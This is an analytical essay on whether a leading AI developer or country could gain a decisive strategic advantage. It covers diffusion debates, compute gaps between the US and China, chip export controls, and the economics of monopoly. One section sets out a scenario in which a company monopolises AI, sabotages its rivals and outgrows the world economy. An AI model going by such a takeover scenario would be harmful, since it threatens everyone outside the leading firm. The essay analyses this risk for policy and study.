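Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, expects the leader to advance faster than rivals can copy it. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) responds to people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects close together and coalitions restraining the leader. Kokotajlo argued that an industrial power 30 years ahead of the others could have taken over the world. If AI makes progress 10 times faster, a lead of three years would be enough, and if 100 times faster, about four months.

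No country got that far ahead during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo's later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* suggests this was because spies and imitators had decades to steal from a whole economy. An AI company, by contrast, could keep its ideas secret for the few months or years that mattered. Replying to Davidson in 2025, Kokotajlo added that people who take apart a new product still work at human speed, even if AI designed it a hundred times faster than people could have. The product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. Few people would also be in a position to leak the research once AI was doing it.

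Davidson answered that the imitators would have powerful AI too, and that copying a product should speed up at least as much as inventing one. Davidson also thought that companies reveal more by selling products and publishing than they lose to spies. In the equation, Kokotajlo expects d to stay roughly fixed, while Davidson expects it to rise with L.

Both could be right, depending on how far behind the rival is. A rival a few weeks behind has AI nearly as good as the leader's and can copy quickly, while one a year behind may lack AI good enough to help it understand what it is trying to copy. In the past, countries that were further behind often grew faster because they had more to copy. With AI, falling behind could also make rivals worse at copying, so diffusion would keep small gaps from growing but not large ones.

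Copying can also fail to close the leader's advantage even when no part of that advantage reinforces itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models two gaps between rivals, one in the quality of their AI and one in how widely they use it, each measured as the logarithm of a ratio. If diffusion closes the quality gap at a rate of 0.14 a year, that gap on its own halves in five years. But better AI leads to wider use, and wider use provides data for better AI. If diffusion closes the gap in use at the same rate, but each gap adds to the other at a rate above 0.14 a year, both widen indefinitely.

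Sytsma tested 4,000 combinations of assumptions about these and other links, including one from income to new hardware. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he reports that between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs ended with the leader's income at 100 times the follower's and the gap still growing. In 96 per cent of those cases, better AI directly sped up further AI progress. Only 82 runs reached that outcome without this effect, nearly all because the leader could use its income to buy hardware faster than the follower could respond.

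These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and leaves out alliances. Sytsma notes in a footnote that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, the gap would stop widening at some very large but finite size, though this could still leave a follower with a hundredth of the leader's income.

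### A company that outgrows the world

A single company could limit diffusion more easily than a country could, because it can refuse sales that would help its rivals without restraining other firms. But it would start with far fewer resources. Davidson describes how it might still outgrow the rest of the world.

The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by being the first to automate AI research, using its lead to attract investment and buy up most of the world's compute, and then lobbying against its rivals or sabotaging them to keep them behind. As AI came to do most of the world's thinking, the company would control nearly all of it.

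It would then need factories, robots and other physical capital, of which the world has about $400 trillion worth. Even if it spent $1 trillion a year, it could never buy more than everybody else has, so it would have to build capital that can produce more of itself. Davidson supposes that the company has acquired $1 trillion of such capital and has nine months before a rival catches up in AI. If the capital doubles every month, it doubles nine times:

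$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

The company would then own more than the rest of the world. It would need all the available time, because eight doublings would bring it to only $256 trillion. Davidson originally expected capital to double about once a year after AGI arrives. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months.

Davidson later revised this part of the argument. The estimate should be based on the technology the company has at the end of a software intelligence explosion, when its AI might be far beyond AGI and able to design much better robots. Until then, its rivals are still behind in AI and the company can keep improving its designs. Davidson therefore came to think fast enough doubling was more plausible than the original estimate implied, but still thought it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

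The company would also depend on other firms' manufacturing knowledge. In the exchange with Kokotajlo, Davidson said that ASML, for example, could demand a large share of the profits or wait six months and deal with the next AI company instead. Kokotajlo thought the leader could get around this by hiring away ASML's staff, buying from its suppliers or taking it over. Davidson expected that replacing ASML would take many months even with much better AI, and the leader in this scenario has only nine months.

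## How far apart the AI rivals are in late 2026

A leader's chance of outgrowing its rivals depends partly on how far ahead it already is. The best evidence on this comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It measures compute in "H100-equivalents", the number of H100 chips that could do the same work. The H100 is a 2022 chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. The unit is rough because Epoch AI converts chips only by their top speed at one kind of arithmetic.

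### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimated in October that the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026. 何 (2026) reported the estimates in Taiwan in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 10 per cent of the compute but 18 per cent of the chips, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Epoch AI worked mainly from customs records, because nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging. But those records don't show who ends up using a chip. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia over the internet, the records place them in Malaysia, so China can probably draw on more than its 10 per cent.

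A country with 72 per cent of all resources would be predominant in Niou and Ordeshook's game. But compute is only one resource, and the American share belongs to companies that compete with one another. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's share, the largest, at about a quarter of the world total, so the other four averaged less than 12 per cent each. Google alone seems to have more than twice as much compute as China, although the two estimates use different methods. No company is close to owning half of the world's compute, even though the United States as a whole has well over half. Whether the world has a predominant actor in compute depends on how far the American government can direct these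 companies.

The company figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI combines Nvidia's disclosures with analysts' estimates and the companies' reported spending, and it can't identify the owners of a significant minority of chips.

The companies that own AI chips are also not always the ones that use them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, and that Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, which has its own leading models. Epoch AI also lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre owned by another competitor, SpaceXAI. Like a country that rents its compute abroad, these companies could lose it if the supplier, which may be a competitor, withdrew.

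### Estimating a data centre from its roof

Outsiders often have to estimate the size of Chinese data centres from satellite images. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) did this for one of the largest, the Inner Mongolia site of Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips.

Chips turn electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment indicates how much power the computers inside can use. Cottier and Bye identified the cooling units on each roof and ignored buildings with too few of them for AI work. They looked for moving fans and water vapour to see which buildings were running. They then worked out which chips Huawei had been selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

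That comes to about 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 per cent of the compute at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, which would give Horinger between 3 and 12 per cent of Colossus 2's compute. The top of that range is almost four times the bottom, for a single site, while in the coalition models a counting error of less than 1 per cent could cause rivals to misjudge a leader.

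Horinger is growing, but more slowly than the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, up about 74 per cent in 18 months. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continues, the record will grow about sixfold over the same 18 months, and Horinger will fall from 7 per cent of the largest site's capacity to about 2 per cent.

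One site is a small sample, and Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. But China is also far behind in national figures. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China has three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centres in operation or under construction.

### Why China has buildings but not enough chips

China is much closer to the United States in total data-centre capacity, but it lacks advanced chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 24 gigawatts of capacity in China and 56 in the United States.

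Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's best chip does about a seventh as much work as Nvidia's, so the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes is roughly 25 times smaller. Export controls stop Huawei's manufacturer from buying the machines that print the densest chips, and China probably won't have its own until after 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by making bigger chips and linking 8,192 of them into one system, but Somala and Bye expect it to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

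Memory is another obstacle, because AI chips need a special, fast kind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, and that this lead will shrink to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly 3 times to 9 times over the same period.

| Measure | American lead over China | Direction |
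|---|---|---|
| Data centres of all kinds, by power | 2.3 to 1 | Unclear |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | About 7 to 1 | Widening |
| Colossus 2 compared with Horinger | 14 to 1 | Probably widening |
| Nvidia's output in 2026 compared with Huawei's | About 25 to 1 | Steady, at about four years |

The lead in compute acquired is smaller than the lead in chip output partly because Chinese companies have also bought Nvidia chips. If they could no longer buy them, the 7 to 1 lead would gradually move towards 25 to 1.

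American companies are also spending far more. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in one year, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

### How many months behind the models are

Chinese AI models are much closer to the American ones than these figures might suggest. Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months on average since 2023* (2026) puts the shortest lag at 4 months and the longest at 14. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a US House committee that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind.

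China's lag of seven months is surprisingly short for a country with a seventh of the leader's compute. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that the world's AI compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, China has the compute the leader had about 20 months earlier, so if models depended on compute alone, the best Chinese ones might be 20 months behind. Copying and more efficient methods may explain the difference of about a year. This calculation is rough because national totals don't show how much compute a laboratory concentrates on one model.

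Others think the gap has almost gone. A Stanford University study, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, concluded that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". The disagreement may be partly about whether to measure the gap in test scores or in time. Suppose the leading model scores 95 out of 100 on a test and its rival scores 93. If the leader scored 93 seven months ago, the rival is seven months behind, although only two points separate them. As tests get too easy for the best models, scores converge even if the delay stays the same.

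Open-weight models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, have caught up faster. In late 2024, Epoch AI's *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* put them about a year behind the best closed models. A year later, its *Open-weight models lag state-of-the-art by around 3 months on average* (2025) put the average lag at about three months. That figure is hard to reconcile with the seven-month Chinese lag, since many of the best open models are Chinese, so neither should be taken as precise.

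The gap may be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and an American crackdown on copying. This is a forecast, and nine months is only a little above the past average. The lag between public models seems to have narrowed from 2024 to 2025, and no measurement yet shows that it has widened since.

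### What the leaders have not released

Comparisons of public models leave out models that developers haven't released. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released, Retraction Watch reported. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models. But a company that is behind has more reason to release early, because it needs customers and attention, so these comparisons probably understate the gap.

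Developers also use AI to build the next AI, and a rival can't copy this by studying the finished product. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those in writing the code that serves models to users.

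It isn't clear how much of the improvement is due to better agents. Researchers choose what to hand over, and they may have learnt which tasks suit an agent. They may also have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the figures understate how much the agents have improved. Research also doesn't go twice as fast when agents complete half of these tasks, since people still direct and check the work.

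Anthropic reports a similar change, with its staff merging eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes individual researchers more than twice as productive. His argument appears in a July note in the *Notes* series of METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

This kind of research needs a lot of compute. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a lab with 1,000 researchers would spend $600 million over 250 working days. Developers pay less than list price for their own models, but a rival with a tenth of the compute still couldn't run as many agents.

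The most striking sign of acceleration is in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's prediction error is called "loss". In November, OpenAI published the loss of its successive models on the company's own code, which was not in their training data. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

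If that pace continued, OpenAI would make as much progress in six months as it used to make in three and a half years. A rival that stayed six months behind would be much further behind in ability than before, as in the growth models.

But these data come from one company and don't show whether Google, Anthropic or any Chinese developer has sped up as well. Loss on OpenAI's code also doesn't directly measure what a model can do. The data are good evidence that one of the leaders has sped up, and weaker evidence that its lead is growing.

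### How the technology gets across

The easiest way to copy a model is to download it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had brought a year of unresolved policy arguments into one news cycle. American companies can use such models too, so publishing them shows China's competitors what its developers have achieved.

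Distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, requires access to the rival's product but not to its weights or staff. Anything a company uses only internally is safe from distillation.

Staff take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Moves like that help keep American companies close in capability, but they do less for developers in countries where few of these employees move.

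Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the chips and cloud services behind America's lead also help Chinese models to spread. A company in a third country might rent American chips to run a Chinese model. China would then gain users even though the United States had the larger share of compute, and counting chips would not show that gain.

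Until recently, Chinese developers could also rent the chips they weren't allowed to import. For example, a Chinese laboratory could train a model over the internet on Nvidia chips in a Southeast Asian data centre.

### The rule of 19 November

American controls on AI chips have generally tightened since October 2022, but the Commerce Department loosened them in January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the department stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing applications case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more compute than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Sales on that scale would have narrowed the gap more than anything Huawei had planned.

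In November the department tightened the controls again. It said in Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.)

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips sent anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, or in certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip power. An H100 has about 15,800 units,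 so the threshold equals about 760 H100s, or less than 1 per cent of the compute at Horinger. The rule adds together the compute of data centres that are linked to work as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

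The same rule repeals an export control on model weights, which the government had already said it wouldn't enforce. American policy therefore focuses on keeping compute from China and does much less to restrict trained models.

It is too early to measure the effect. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. Moonshot has reason to exaggerate the harm if it hopes to change the policy, but the prediction is plausible because so little Chinese hardware is available to replace the overseas chips it rents.

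The rule may be hard to enforce because it depends on what an exporter knows, and a customer can hide its parent company. Chip sellers also have a great deal to gain from China. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) compares the Chinese market's appeal for Nvidia's former chief executive to that of the ring in Tolkien's novels. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* expects something between a more transactional policy towards China and much stricter enforcement.

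### What DeepSeek can do with Huawei's chips

The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make Huawei's chips work. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, was still running its models mostly on Western chips, and that using Huawei's had delayed the training of its next model. But in December 2026, according to TechNode, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

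Training a new model is harder than running a finished one because it requires tens of thousands of chips to work together for months, but there are claims that Chinese chips can do it too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is right, Chinese developers can train large models without Nvidia chips, though not necessarily as cheaply or as often.

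DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). If each does half the work of an H100, as Somala and Bye estimate for the Ascend 950, the site would have about 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a tenth of Huawei's output for 2026, but only about 7 per cent of what Colossus 2 already has.

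## Whether competition between firms prevents concentration

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but no single company owns close to half of it. Many people trust competition to keep ownership divided, because high profits attract new firms that undercut the leader or make something better. Economists have studied for decades whether that pressure outweighs the leader's advantages. Their answers depend largely on how predictable research is and how much it costs to keep up.

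### Who gets the next invention

A monopolist can often afford to pay more for an invention than a newcomer can. The economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery showed this in 1982 with a model in which two firms race for a patent and the one that spends more on research always gets it. Gilbert explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) that the race then works like an auction.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year, and a new production method would raise that to 110. If a newcomer patents the method first, the two firms compete and prices fall, leaving the newcomer with 40 a year and the old monopolist with 30. The newcomer would pay at most 40 a year for the patent. The monopolist would pay up to 80, the difference between 110 and 30. Even if it never used the patent, it would pay up to 70 to keep earning 100 instead of 30. The monopolist can outbid the newcomer whenever a monopoly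 earns more than two competitors earn together, as it does here (110 compared with 70).

The result assumes that the patent closes off every other way into the market and that the monopolist has no existing competitors. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, noticed that it also assumes nobody can sell a patent. If firms can sell patents, a newcomer that is better at research always wins the race, but that need not end the monopoly, because the newcomer could sell its patent to the monopolist. In the example, both would be better off at any price between 40 and 80 a year.

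Research also rarely works like an auction, because spending more raises a firm's chance of a discovery but doesn't guarantee one. In Reinganum's *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1984), which models this uncertainty, the monopolist invests less than its challenger and loses the race more often than it wins.

A monopolist gains less from an invention than a newcomer does, because the invention partly replaces the monopolist's own profits. Suppose a new product makes the old one worthless and will earn 150 for whoever invents it. The newcomer has no existing profits to replace, so success is worth the full 150 to it. The monopolist already earns 100, so if nobody else would have made the invention, success brings it only 50 more. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the newcomer would have succeeded, success is worth 80 to the monopolist on average, still much less than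 150.

Reinganum later extended the model to a series of inventions, each of which makes the last one obsolete. The current leader always invests less than each of its challengers, so challengers keep replacing the leader. But each winner takes the whole market until the next invention, so rivalry in this model doesn't prevent concentration at any given time.

Gilbert notes that the monopolist's advantage can return when the old product is still a good substitute for the new one. He finds plausible examples in which the monopolist invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate even though discovery is uncertain.

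AI has features of both economic models. A new leading AI model doesn't usually make rival models worthless, which favours the firms already in the market. But no AI developer has a patent that could shut everyone else out, and none has a monopoly to protect yet. If one of four leading developers outspent a newcomer to keep it out, the other three would share the benefit without paying, much as states free-ride on whichever state resists a leading one.

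### When the gap between two firms widens

Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, asked whether the leader or the follower works harder when two firms compete for a long time. They found that the gap tends to move in whichever direction raises the two firms' combined payoff. An example with invented profits shows why:

| | Leader | Follower | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
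| Level | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| One step apart | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Two steps apart | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Suppose the firms are one step apart, and will next be either level or two steps apart. The leader will earn 30 or 95, so it has 65 at stake. The follower will earn 30 or 5, so it has 25 at stake. The leader therefore has reason to work harder. The difference between their stakes, 40, equals how much more the two firms earn together when they are two steps apart than when they are level.

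If each firm earned 55 when they were level, perhaps because their customers had different tastes, the follower would have 50 at stake and the leader 40, so the gap would tend to close. Budd and colleagues also found exceptions that come from the cost of effort. In some equilibria the follower works harder even though everything else favours the leader.

Fierce competition can favor the leading firm, because a small lead is very valuable when customers readily switch to whichever product is slightly better or cheaper. Gilbert describes a model by Jan Boone in which a better production method is worth most to the most efficient firm if firms compete aggressively, and most to the least efficient firm if they don't.

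Even a small lead can make a rival drop out of a race at the start. In one model from Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues' *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm's chance of making a discovery grows with its experience, and both firms would lose money if both continued to the end. The firm that started first will be the first to reach the point where it can afford to continue. Both firms know this, so the follower drops out immediately, even if its chance of making the discovery was almost as good as the leader's.

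The follower has reason to stay in the race if it can leapfrog the leader. This is possible when research has several stages and the follower might reach the next one first by luck, or when firms learn what their rivals are doing only after a delay. As that delay shrinks to nothing, the leader can again win uncontested. Openness about research could therefore help a leading AI developer protect its position, although rivals who hope to form a coalition against a leader also need good information.

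OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google had far more money and computers than any start-up and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But if AI systems come to do most of the research on their successors, past progress will count for more, and a follower may find it harder to jump ahead.

Followers also have a reason to choose research methods that are less likely to succeed. Cabral (2000), in *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, modelled two firms that spend the same amount but choose between two methods. If they choose the same one, they succeed or fail together and the gap stays the same, so the follower tends to try the other. If the leader's method has a 50 per cent chance of success and the follower's has 45 per cent, the gap widens 27.5 per cent of the time and narrows 22.5 per cent of the time.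 Cabral suspected that races with more than two firms would be more complicated.

A leader may also become complacent. Gilbert reports simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which a firm with a large stock of knowledge sometimes relies on it and spends less, while the follower spends more to catch up.

### Why a bigger market may not have room for more firms

In a standard model of equal competitors, a growing market supports more firms if the fixed cost of being in the business stays the same. Each of n firms earns S/n² before fixed costs, where S is the size of the market, and new firms enter until that profit only just covers the fixed cost. With a fixed cost of 4, a market of 64 supports four firms, and one of 6,400 supports 40.

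John Sutton studied markets in which the fixed cost grows with the size of the market. His *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) covers twenty food and drink industries in six countries, where firms compete partly through advertising. A campaign that wins over 1 per cent of customers is worth a hundred times as much in a market a hundred times as large, so firms in bigger markets spend more. The table compares a constant fixed cost with one that is always a sixteenth of the market.

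| Size of the market | Firms if the fixed cost stays at 4 | Fixed cost at a sixteenth of the market | Firms in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 256 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 6,400 | 40 | 400 | 4 |

A newcomer to the largest market could still choose to spend only 4, but its product would be much worse or much less well known than its rivals'. The firms' competition for customers keeps the market concentrated.

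Román's *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* found this pattern in Chile. Larger markets were less concentrated in types of shop where advertising matters less, but among supermarkets, concentration didn't vary with market size. But Sutton's theory predicts only a minimum level of concentration, not how far above it a market will be, and Gilbert points out that the minimum can be quite low.

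Sutton's theory seems to fit AI developers well, because they can spend more on training to get a better model. OpenAI's annualised revenue grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025. Yet in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) still count only about four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. The number of leaders hardly changed as the market grew enormously, as the theory predicts, although two or three years is a short test.

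### A century of larger firms

The longest record of corporate concentration comes from American tax statistics. *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration* (Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann, 2024) uses them to estimate the largest corporations' share of the economy from 1918 to 2018. The top 0.1 per cent of corporations held 47 per cent of all corporate assets in the early 1930s and 88 per cent by 2018. In manufacturing, the 100 largest firms' share of assets rose from about 20 per cent in 1909 to more than 50 per cent in the 1970s.

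Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services and retail afterwards. A 2021 draft of the study found that the timing of the rise in each industry closely matched how heavily the industry was investing in research and information technology. This fits Sutton's account, though other causes could produce the same pattern.

These figures don't show one firm taking over, because the top 0.1 per cent consists of thousands of companies. Kwon and colleagues note that studies of much smaller groups, such as the top 20, tend to find weaker trends. Competition has evidently not stopped large firms as a group from gaining share from small ones, though it may have stopped any single large firm from pulling ahead of the rest.

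Economists also disagree about what they can infer about competition from national figures. In a market of ten equal-sized towns with one independent shop each, a chain might open a branch in every town and take half the trade. The largest firm's share of the national market would rise from 10 to 50 per cent, but the largest share in each town would fall from 100 to 50 per cent, and customers would gain a choice. Kwon and colleagues accept that concentration can fall in particular places or products while it rises nationally, and they make no claim about market power, the ability to charge more than a competitive price. Corporate profitability had no long-term trend over the century, which suggests that concentration and market power did not simply rise together.

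Competition may itself cause concentration. Autor, Dorn and colleagues argue in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* that new technology and global trade have pushed sales towards the most productive firms in each industry. These "superstar" firms spend a smaller part of their revenue on wages. Suppose two firms of equal size pay out 50 per cent and 70 per cent of the value they create in wages, so that workers get 60 per cent overall. If the first firm grows to 80 per cent of the market, workers get 54 per cent, although neither firm has changed the share it pays. Autor and colleagues examined American census data since 1982 and found that the fall in labour's share came mainly from shifts of this kind between firms. Labour's share also fell most in the industries where concentration had risen most.

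On this account, the market becomes more concentrated because customers choose the better firm. A leading AI developer could gain a very large market share in the same way, without doing anything unfair to its rivals.

A high share matters less if a different firm holds it every few years. The tax statistics can't show whether this happens, because they group firms by size and leave out their names, but research spending gives some indication. Firms that were among America's top 200 in research in 1976 still accounted for more than half of the top 200's research spending in 2003. Christian Le Bas and Giuseppe Scellato reviewed 33 studies of whether innovative firms stay innovative, and classed 25 as finding high persistence and only two as finding low. Leading firms do lose their places, but usually over decades, and a firm that led in AI for that long would have plenty of time to use its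 lead.

### Rivals or the state

Three of the most powerful companies in history faced competitors, with very different results, but in each case a government finally broke the company's power.

Standard Oil refined about 90 per cent of America's oil around 1880. After the Texas oil discoveries of 1901, new companies such as Gulf and Texaco grew up outside its control, and by 1911 Standard's share had fallen to roughly two-thirds. That year the Supreme Court ordered it split into 34 companies. By then rivals had weakened Standard Oil considerably, and might have continued to, but it was still by far the largest refiner.

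Competition reduced AT&T's share of the telephone business only temporarily. After the company's first telephone patents expired in the 1890s, thousands of independent companies entered the market, and by 1907 they ran about half of America's telephones. AT&T then regained control of most of the network by buying many of the independents and refusing to connect others to its long-distance lines.

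The American government limited AT&T's power through a legal settlement in 1956 and broke up the company in 1984. According to Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, the 1956 settlement made AT&T license more than 7,800 patents for free and barred it from other industries. Inventions building on those patents then increased by 15 per cent in fields outside telecommunications, and many of these inventions came from small and medium-sized firms. The settlement also revealed that AT&T had invented an answering machine and a speakerphone but kept them off the market for fear of harming its business. An AI developer without close rivals might similarly keep its best systems to itself.

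The English East India Company is the closest of the three to what people fear from AI, because it governed much of India and at its height had an army of more than 200,000 men. Commercial rivals did little to stop it. A second English company, which Parliament chartered in 1698, merged with it about ten years later, and the East India Company defeated its French competitor in India by force. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and with China in 1833. The British government took over rule of India in 1858, after a rebellion that began among the company's soldiers.

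Parliament could control the East India Company because the company depended on it. The company's directors were in London, its soldiers were in India, and it needed Parliament to renew its charter every twenty years. Standard Oil and AT&T had no soldiers. These cases suggest that states can control very powerful companies, but only while the state is clearly stronger at home.

Famous antitrust cases are also a biased sample, since a monopoly that loses to its rivals may never end up in court. MySpace, for example, was once the leading social network but collapsed quickly after Facebook entered the market.

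### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. The usual examples are railways and power grids, which are expensive to build and cheap to use. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI may be similar, because a model is expensive to train but each answer costs very little. They add that a popular model collects more data from its users, which improves it and attracts more users.

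Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the size of the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that running OpenAI's models for its users costs around $5 billion a year, while the company's expected revenue for 2025 is more than $13 billion. On these figures, one firm could serve all of those users for $6 billion, and two firms that split the users would need $7 billion because each would have to train a model.

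This is still a natural monopoly by the strict definition, since one firm is cheaper than two. But two firms would cost only about 17 per cent more, which revenue would easily cover. The figures therefore support the claim that the market has room for several firms, though not the essay's title.

Sutton's theory suggests a stronger objection. Goldstein and Salib compare today's training costs with today's revenue, but developers decide how much to spend on training, and they spend more as the market grows. GPT-4 cost about $100 million, and the estimate for GPT-5 is ten times that. If spending keeps pace with revenue, the market will still have room for only a few leaders, however large it gets.

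Goldstein and Salib put more weight on "fast followers", which make models nearly as good as the best ones a little later and much more cheaply. They cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which was considerably better than GPT-4, for just over $5 million, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 had cost. DeepSeek's figure excludes earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI's published figure does too.

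According to the essay, a model as good as the leader's is cheap to train six months later, but the rate at which training costs halve doesn't by itself imply this. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million after six months, and the cost would take more than two years to fall to $100 million. DeepSeek's V3 cost less than the trend would predict, but it came out 21 months after GPT-4.

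Followers also benefit from the steeply diminishing returns to training compute. Suppose a model's error rate falls by 11 per cent each time its developer uses ten times as much compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute then has an error rate only 12 per cent higher. Its model would be good enough for many customers, especially at a much lower price. It might not be good enough for a cyberattack or a race to automate research, where a small difference in error can decide whether a long task succeeds.

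Goldstein and Salib also think user data has stopped mattering much. Since late 2024, developers have made most of their progress through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and its developer reinforces the behavior that led to correct ones. Well-designed problems are the scarce input, and a company can write them without having hundreds of millions of users. This is a good reply to the argument about data, but users also bring in money, which developers need for the engineers and chips that reinforcement learning requires.

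Prices have fallen very quickly. OpenAI charged $10 for its o3 model to read a million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), and in August 2025 it charged $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5. A secure monopolist would have little reason to cut its price by seven-eighths. But leading developers were also losing money. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses to investment in research and growth, which seems likely. Even so, only firms whose investors will accept large losses can compete this way, and prices could rise again once some firms drop out.

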